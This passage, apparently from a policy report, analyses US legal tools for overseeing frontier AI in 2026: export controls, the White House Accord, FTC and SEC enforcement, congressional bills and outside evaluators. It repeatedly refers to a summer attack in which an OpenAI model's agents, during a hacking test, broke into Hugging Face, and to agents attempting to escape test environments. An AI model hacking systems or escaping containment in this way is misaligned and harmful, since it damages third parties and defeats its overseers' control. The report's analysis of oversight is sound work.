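CAISI also has no statute, so a Commerce Secretary could close it. On 25 June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would establish it as the Center for AI Security and Innovation (House Science Committee, 2026). A statute would make the office harder to abolish but would not by itself make testing compulsory.

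### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry to meet the needs of national defence. Section 705 lets the government collect information about the country's industrial base, and is the closest thing to a federal power to demand answers from AI developers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the act to make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations report their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in adversarial tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished a rule on regular reporting.

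A president could make similar demands again, but most of the act will expire unless Congress keeps renewing it. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but the risk of prison might worry its executives.

A court would probably let the government use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to ask a developer about a model's hacking ability, which plainly bears on national defence. It would probably not uphold an order to make the model safer, because section 705 covers only information. The act's other main power lets the government make companies accept its contracts and fill them first. That could force a developer to supply a model, whereas a safety regulator usually wants to hold one back. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act to make Anthropic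 lift its restrictions on military use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### Federal purchasing

The government can also refuse to buy a model that fails a safety test. A 1949 statute lets the president set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A safety condition could take the same form. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make federal sales depend on an assessment linked to CAISI. It warns that the condition would work only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

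Courts have limited what a president can demand of contractors. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 probably did not allow a rule requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. A condition on the model an agency buys would be easier to defend than one on how the developer tests its other models.

Losing a federal sale may also cost a developer little. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, so these sales brought in almost no revenue at first. Being blacklisted is worse, because it can drive away private customers that do business with the government. After the February dispute, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the courts disagreed about whether to suspend the measure during the litigation.

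### The events of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies must then design a framework through which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify. Developers that take part give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

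The order does not claim any power to license models. Section 3(c), which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes, says that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the courts would have stopped a compulsory scheme at once, because the order invokes no statute that could support one. The Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War on similar grounds in *Youngstown* (1952).

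Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter under an existing export control statute. Such a letter tells one company that it needs an export licence for particular products. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and followed researchers' discovery that users could get around their safeguards. Mills adds that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon apparently prompted the letter.

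The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but Americans also lost access when Anthropic withdrew both models. Export law can treat a foreign national living in the United States as a foreign recipient, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality can be sure of complying only by blocking everyone. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

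On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). No public order compelled OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor.

The limited release did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July, which came from OpenAI's own test. A review that begins up to 30 days before release may come too late to cover tests run during development.

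### Was the export-control letter lawful?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports for reasons of national security or foreign policy. The department has used "is-informed" letters, which tell a company that specific exports require a licence. In 2022, for example, it used them to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling certain advanced chips to China without one. An exported chip physically leaves the country, but someone who uses Claude over the internet receives only its answers, while the model's weights stay in a data centre.

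An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the department could rely on "deemed exports", which occur when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national. A model's answers might contain such technology. But answers the model has not yet written offer only "potential access" to it, which the department's export bureau has said is not a release. The department also could not easily have used its list of controlled items, because the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025.

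The government has a better argument for barring a developer from serving customers involved in foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence. Export law also controls Americans' support for those activities, so the Commerce Department might lawfully impose this narrower restriction. That would not justify cutting off foreign customers who are involved in neither.

Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges hesitate to overrule the government on national security, but since *Loper Bright* (2024) they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The department's case looks weak under its own published rules.

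Even a weak legal case may be enough to make a company comply. The civil penalty for breaking export controls is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Few executives would ignore the letter and wait for a court to rule in their favour. The restriction on Anthropic lasted 19 days, which is too short for most lawsuits to reach a judgment.

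### Does this amount to licensing?

Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* calls the administration's framework licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

A licensing system forbids an activity unless an authority permits it. It normally also sets out what applicants must show and how long a decision will take, and gives rejected applicants reasons and a way to appeal. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval process for new drugs has all of these features.

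| Feature | FDA drug approval | Framework under the June order | Export-control letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release forbidden without permission | Yes | No | Yes, where the release counts as an export |
| Criteria | Safety and effectiveness, set by statute | Classified benchmark; unpublished framework | None published for AI models |
| Deadline | 180 days in the statute, often longer in practice | Access up to 30 days before release; no published deadline for a decision | None for the letter; normally 90 days for a licence application |
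| Reasons | Yes | No published duty to give them | Yes, before refusing a licence |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a court | None published | Within the Commerce Department; limited court review |

A developer may lawfully release a model without using the framework, so the framework is not by itself a licensing system. The export-control letter had legal force and came with some of the usual procedures, but those procedures were designed for shipping goods and did not specify how strong Anthropic had to make a model's safeguards.

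The pressure on developers can still fairly be called "de facto licensing", because a company that knows the government can force a model off the market has good reason to seek approval first, even if the law does not require it. But the arrangement is less orderly than licensing. A company that meets the criteria for a licence is normally entitled to one, so a licence protects its holder as well as the public. In June, no developer could know what would satisfy the government. Transformer called the action "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release, and because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic.

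The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but declined to make it public. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Some secrecy is justified, because a benchmark is of little use once developers have seen the questions, and foreign governments could learn from it which abilities worry Washington most. Those reasons don't justify hiding the deadlines or the appeal procedure, if there are any. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* includes the objection that most of the companies' staff lack the security clearance to learn how the system works.

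The system also does little to enforce a safety standard outside an emergency. The government can identify the company and impose a severe sanction, but there is no public duty that the company could have met beforehand. By contrast, the European Commission must normally hear the developer before it withdraws a model.

### Three proposals in Congress

A statute could supply the missing duty and procedure. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that there was no consensus on one and that President Trump still opposed regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were then discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, but that their draft would also override state AI laws. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation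 (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government rather than by AI companies, and for states to remain free to go further.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
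|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, including CAISI |
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations in the July version | Release of an advanced model | Use of a frontier model inside or outside the company |
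| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power to block a model | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes; no release without approval | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
| Liability | No special rule reported | No special rule reported | Developer liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
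| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original with four co-sponsors on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It was the frontier oversight part of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. The July version used the same compute threshold as California's SB 53, but gave heavier duties to developers that had spent more on AI over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The California law uses annual revenue instead, which is a worse measure for a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sold very little.

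The July version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its release. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group that praised the bill, notes that it would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Critics had already attacked the longer draft for overriding state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

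The bill's critics also doubt that its regulator could do the job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July version gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post created in a single line among the definitions. The regulations were due within 180 days, and it seems unrealistic to expect a new official to hire staff and write rules for the world's most advanced AI companies in that time. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of her revision on 19 November and promised the full text later, so she has had a chance to fix this.

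A more basic objection is that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so an outside organisation would have no federal minimum against which to judge a model. Supporters consider this a strength. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argues, in a collection of statements from Capitol Releases, that AI develops too fast for fixed rules and that independent verifiers competing for business can keep up better. Those verifiers may also compete by being lenient, unless the government checks their work.

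Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, was not satisfied with the July version's treatment of containment. He pressed for new language after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

#### The MONITOR Act

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act would at least give that practice a statutory basis.

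The best objection to licensing is that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of power for whichever administration inherits it, as the James Madison Institute warned in May. The June action lends weight to this warning because it affected a company that the administration was already fighting. But the administration acted under existing law, so rejecting a licensing bill would not remove the danger. A statute with published criteria and prompt appeals might reduce it.

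Requiring approval before release would also have done little about the summer's break-ins. A licensing authority could make safe testing a condition of approval, but that condition would not apply to a model the company never intended to release.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that breaches would carry civil penalties and that the rules would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

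Its liability rule fits the test case well because Hugging Face could hold OpenAI responsible for what the agents did, even though OpenAI had not intended it. Penalties could also discourage hacking tests here, but a rule that covers only harm to outsiders seems reasonable because a developer can avoid liability by isolating its tests properly.

The draft is also the first bill to address the speed of AI progress directly. CAISI, which today tests models by invitation, would gain the power to make companies set limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow and keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

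Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Until then, the government could stop models but would lack most of the standards meant to guide that power, which is not very different from its position in June 2026.

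A federal statute could also leave the government with less power than it has now. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Any law that sets conditions for blocking a model may have this effect, because the developer can argue in court that the conditions were not met. Whether the law would be worse than the current situation depends on what those conditions are.

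### Constitutional objections

Companies could challenge a reporting duty as compelled speech, as they might challenge SB 53. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed the government to require commercial advertising to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service, as long as the requirement is not unduly burdensome. A duty to publish an opinion on the chance of a catastrophe is more vulnerable to challenge than a duty to report incidents confidentially to a regulator, because incident reports are mostly factual and do not force the company to deliver a message to the public.

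Licensing raises a different free speech problem, because requiring government permission before publication is a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system. It held that the censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt ruling by a court. If judges applied this test to AI models, the Constitution would require any licensing system for them to include deadlines and appeals.

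Courts might not give model weights full First Amendment protection. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. A law that blocked a model because it could break into computers would also be easier to defend than one that blocked it for its political answers. The MONITOR Act would therefore be easiest to defend if its criteria concerned only a model's capabilities.

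The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could face a challenge under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker when asked for their guest records. The Court recognises an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms. Frontier AI is not yet one of them, so Congress would be wise to include a quick way to contest an evaluator's demands.

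An express statute would be easier to defend in court than a rule based on existing powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency could decide certain questions of great economic and political importance. A compulsory licensing system based on the 2018 export statute would clearly be open to challenge on this ground, whereas the MONITOR Act would meet the requirement by granting the power explicitly.

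The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will control the new Congress, but to enact a bill they would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

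## When a voluntary commitment can be enforced

While Congress debates these bills, the main national commitment on controls and audits is one that companies made voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Nobody can sue a company merely for breaking the Accord. But American law penalises companies for breaking some promises, even ones that no statute required them to make, and parts of the Accord are specific enough for such penalties to apply.

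### The White House Accord

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company committed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
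2. an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee this work and receive the auditors' reports.

The accord between Trump and tech executives includes a promise by the companies as well as requests to them. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the text states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A Reuters report by Singh (2026), *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, understates this commitment by saying that the document "asked" and "urged" companies to act.

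Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no penalty. He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the White House then published five. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

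| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene its independent board committee to review whether it is keeping the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

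The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and still have no audit a year later. Each company also sets its own timeline for the controls and writes its own minimum standards.

The wording on break-ins also changed slightly, from access to systems in "unintended" ways in the Accord to "unexpected" ways in the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. After the summer of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that an agent's attempt to escape during testing was unexpected.

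### The commitments of 2023

President Biden's White House obtained similar promises from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Of the Accord's six signatories, only xAI had not made the White House promises.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments, including internal and external adversarial testing, protection of unreleased model weights, and a public report on every significant new model. The Accord does not require public reports, but it covers training, whereas the 2023 commitment to adversarial testing concerned major public releases. The 2023 commitments also had no penalty. The companies said they intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so a company could now argue that California's law or the EU's has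 ended them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored at least 60%.

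The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so it does not prove a breach. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and some of the 16 hardly develop models at all. The score is better evidence of a flaw in the commitments, which made nobody responsible for checking compliance. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed what the companies did.

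*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54% on the paper's scale, three times the current median.

### Deception under the FTC Act

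Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy the FTC has followed since 1983, it must show three things:

1. The company made a claim or left out something important.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

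The FTC's case against Facebook shows how a promise can eventually cost a company billions of dollars. Facebook told users they could restrict information to their friends, but apps that those friends used could still collect it. It also claimed to have verified the security of certain apps when, according to the FTC, it had checked them no more closely than others. Facebook settled in 2012 without paying a fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. But the settlement order banned further misrepresentations about privacy and required outside assessments for 20 years. In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion in a deal that a federal judge approved in 2020.

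The Accord's promise to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" could support a similar case. Suppose that in mid-2027 one of the six companies still had no auditor but was telling customers that it followed the Accord. Reasonable customers would take that public claim to mean that the company had an auditor, and the FTC could disprove it by asking for the auditor's contract.

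The FTC would have a good case. The company might argue that the claim was not material because few people choose a chatbot based on whether its maker signed a White House commitment. But the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and the signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which makes it harder to argue that customers would not care.

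A case over the 31 December deadline alone would be harder to bring, because the White House published that date and a company could argue that it had never made the claim to consumers itself. A company that repeated the date on its own website would lose this defence.

The promise of "robust internal controls" is much harder to enforce, because the FTC would have to prove that the controls were not robust, and the Accord does not define "robust". Courts treat general boasts as "puffery", which reasonable buyers do not take literally. A number is easier to disprove, as in the FTC's 2025 action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text.

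An FTC order can also fail because its wording is vague. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. If the FTC copied "robust internal controls" into an order against an AI developer, that order might fail for the same reason. The order would have to name specific measures, such as testing a model's hacking ability only on machines with no internet access.

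The FTC's willingness to act may be a bigger problem than its authority. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with harmful uses of frontier models, but not the FTC. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in January 2025, is a vice chair of the AI task force and attended the December meeting, so he knows what the companies promised. But he has also been helping to run a cooperative scheme with them. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, though state attorneys general can bring similar cases under state law, as California has done against OpenAI.

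### Misleading investors

Companies that sell shares are also subject to Rule 10b-5, which lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) act against those that knowingly or recklessly mislead investors about a material fact. Investors can sue too, but they must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

The promise of an independent board committee is a good candidate for enforcement, because board minutes would show whether the committee existed and what reports it received. However, breaking a promise does not by itself make it a lie, so an investor would have to show that the company never meant to set up the committee, or that it later claimed to have one when it did not. The investor's loss might also be hard to prove, because news of a missing committee would probably not lower the share price much, though it might if it emerged after a disastrous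 break-in.

The SEC's case against SolarWinds shows how one judge distinguished vague assurances from factual claims. SolarWinds sold network software that Russian hackers altered to spy on its customers. The SEC sued the company in 2023 over what it had told investors about its security. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, treating general assurances in press releases and blog posts as puffery. But he let the SEC pursue its claim about a statement on the company's website, which described specific password rules and access controls that internal documents contradicted. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

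Internal documents could matter just as much in an AI case. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, and that its executives pressed for faster testing. Emails about such events can help show what a company knew when it described its safeguards to investors. Rule 10b-5 covers private share sales as well as trading on a stock exchange.

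The risk is greatest in a public offering, because buyers can sue the company over a materially false statement in an offering document without proving that the company knew it was false. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. A company should therefore take more care in describing its audits in a prospectus than it took in signing the Accord.

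Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee a critical risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed such a case to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company incorporated in Delaware could face a similar claim if the company never set up the safety committee it had promised. But they would normally have a defence if they had made a good-faith effort to oversee safety in another way.

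### Contract and reliance

The Accord is probably not a contract. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, and the government promised the companies nothing. The parties must also intend to be legally bound, and the phrase "morally binding" suggests they did not.

Even if the Accord were a contract with the government, a company harmed by a model could not easily enforce it. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county that ran health clinics sued drug companies for breaking pricing agreements they had signed with the federal government. The Supreme Court held that the county could not sue, even though the agreements were meant to lower prices for clinics like the county's.

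A court can sometimes enforce a promise without a contract, under a rule called promissory estoppel. The promise must be clear, the person who made it must have had reason to expect others to act on it, and someone must have acted on it and been left worse off. Even then, courts enforce the promise only if it would be unjust not to.

Suppose a signatory's AI agents broke into a web hosting company in 2027, and the company sued, citing the Accord's statement about models that "do not hack". The developer would reply that it had promised only to have controls intended to prevent hacking, and that it had such controls but they failed. The company would also have to show that it had acted differently because of the promise, for example by cancelling a security upgrade, which few security teams would admit to doing.

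Earlier cases suggest that the host would lose. Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA after the attacks of 11 September 2001, despite a privacy policy on its website. In 2004 a federal judge dismissed the passengers' lawsuit, partly because they did not claim to have read the policy. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), however, an appeals court allowed a woman to pursue a claim based on reliance. A Yahoo employee had personally assured her that the company would remove fake profiles of her, but the profiles stayed up for about two months. The Accord is closer to the airline's policy, because the companies addressed it to the public and not to a specific person.

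A victim may have a legal claim even if the developer made no commitment. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on California's computer crime statute. Large customers can protect themselves in advance by writing the Accord's commitments and a right to see the audit into their contracts with a developer.

### Promises repeated in government contracts

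As a buyer, the federal government could do the same. If a contract repeated one of the Accord's promises, a company that knowingly broke that promise while claiming payment could violate the False Claims Act. The Justice Department pursued the defence contractor MORSECORP under this law. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. Employees can also start a case and keep part of the money recovered.

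Suppose a contract included the promise that an internal team will make sure that "any issues are remediated". Suppose also that the team found a way out of the test environment, and managers left the gap open for months while the company sent invoices. The government could use the team's report to prove that there was an issue and the engineering records to show that nobody had fixed it. Because the promise covers "any" issues, the company could not argue that the problem was too small to count.

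The government would still have to prove that the promise was material to its decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this requirement "demanding". If an agency knew the company was not keeping its promise and kept paying, the company would have a strong defence.

Unclear wording protects a company less under the False Claims Act than under Section 5. In *Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a company knew its claim was false depends on what it actually believed, not on whether a lawyer could later find a reasonable reading that excused it. An executive who wrote that the company's controls were not "robust" would have trouble arguing afterwards that the word had no fixed meaning.

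The damages depend on the contract. At three times the government's loss, they would be at most $3 under OpenAI's or Anthropic's original $1 offer to federal agencies. But in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a false claim under one of those could lead to much larger damages. The Accord does not itself commit the government to put any of the Accord's promises into contracts.

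### The dispute over self-policing

The administration defends voluntary measures as cooperation. Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that it was hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. The models are complex, but the Accord still requires outsiders to assess the controls on them.

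Speed is a better argument for voluntary commitments. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will have auditors, safety teams and internal standards about four months after signing, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it. Wang and colleagues criticise the 2023 commitments but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and aim to do more than minimise their legal risk.

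Supporters can also present the Accord as a draft for later law. It states that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the agreement was "a start". The Biden White House had also called the 2023 commitments a first step towards binding obligations, but three years later Congress has not made them law. The two sets of promises may have given legislators useful wording, but neither sets a deadline for passing a law.

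Critics object that breaking the Accord has no consequences. Safety advocates quoted in The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) said that "morally binding" is not the same as enforceable. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who signed the Accord, said after the meeting that the mechanism for addressing those risks was "still under discussion".

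The critics are right about the Accord as a whole, but they understate the legal risk of breaking its more specific promises. Those promises concern who checks the controls, but the promise most relevant to the summer's break-ins, to have controls that stop models from hacking, is the hardest to enforce. Companies also have an incentive to keep it hard to enforce, since a lawyer who has read the SolarWinds decision will advise a client to promise "robust" controls and leave out the details. California's SB 53 would require a large developer to follow any of the Accord's promises it copied into its safety framework, which gives it another reason to be vague.

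A company can also leave the Accord whenever it likes. If it withdrew publicly, the FTC would find it harder to argue that the company was still misleading its customers. A developer that withdrew from the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements.

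## Who checks compliance: evaluators and auditors

The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an outside "auditor or evaluator" by the end of 2026. Those terms can cover testing a model, auditing how its developer works, certifying the developer against a standard, or inspecting the developer for a regulator. The Accord calls for an assessment of the company's controls, so testing the model alone would not be enough.

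### Four kinds of outside check

An evaluator gives a model tasks and records what it does. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Because the tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of the model's abilities, METR also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

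A process auditor examines the company, for example by checking which staff can use an unreleased model and whether monitoring software covers everything the model does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early example, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would start operating outside the companies' control.

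A certifier checks a company against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, and issues a certificate if the company meets it. An inspector works for an authority with legal powers. Outside experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model are inspectors in this sense, because the developer risks a fine for refusing them access.

| | Testing a model | Auditing a process | Certifying | Inspecting for a regulator |
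|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer or the tester's donors | The developer or the auditor's donors | The developer | The public, sometimes through fees on developers |
| Who grants access | The developer | The developer | The developer | The authority, using its legal powers |
| Who may publish | The tester, within the limits of its contract | The auditor, within the limits of its contract | The certifier confirms the certificate; the developer usually controls the full report | The authority, subject to confidentiality rules |
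| Who is liable for a wrong finding | The tester, mainly to the developer | The auditor, mainly to the developer | The certifier, mainly to the developer but sometimes to victims | The state, in rare cases |

The last row draws on cases from other fields because there is almost no law on AI evaluators. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly approved a company's false accounts were not liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on the accounts. But in 2021, French appeal courts held the German certifier TÜV Rheinland liable to women who had received defective breast implants, because it had approved the manufacturer's quality system. Governments are better protected from such claims. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that federal regulators had negligently supervised a savings bank.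 A wrong finding by an outsider does not normally excuse the developer from its own legal duties.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

Since October 2026, Anthropic has let some METR staff work almost as if they were its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six evaluators equipment and workspace in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. The evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions.

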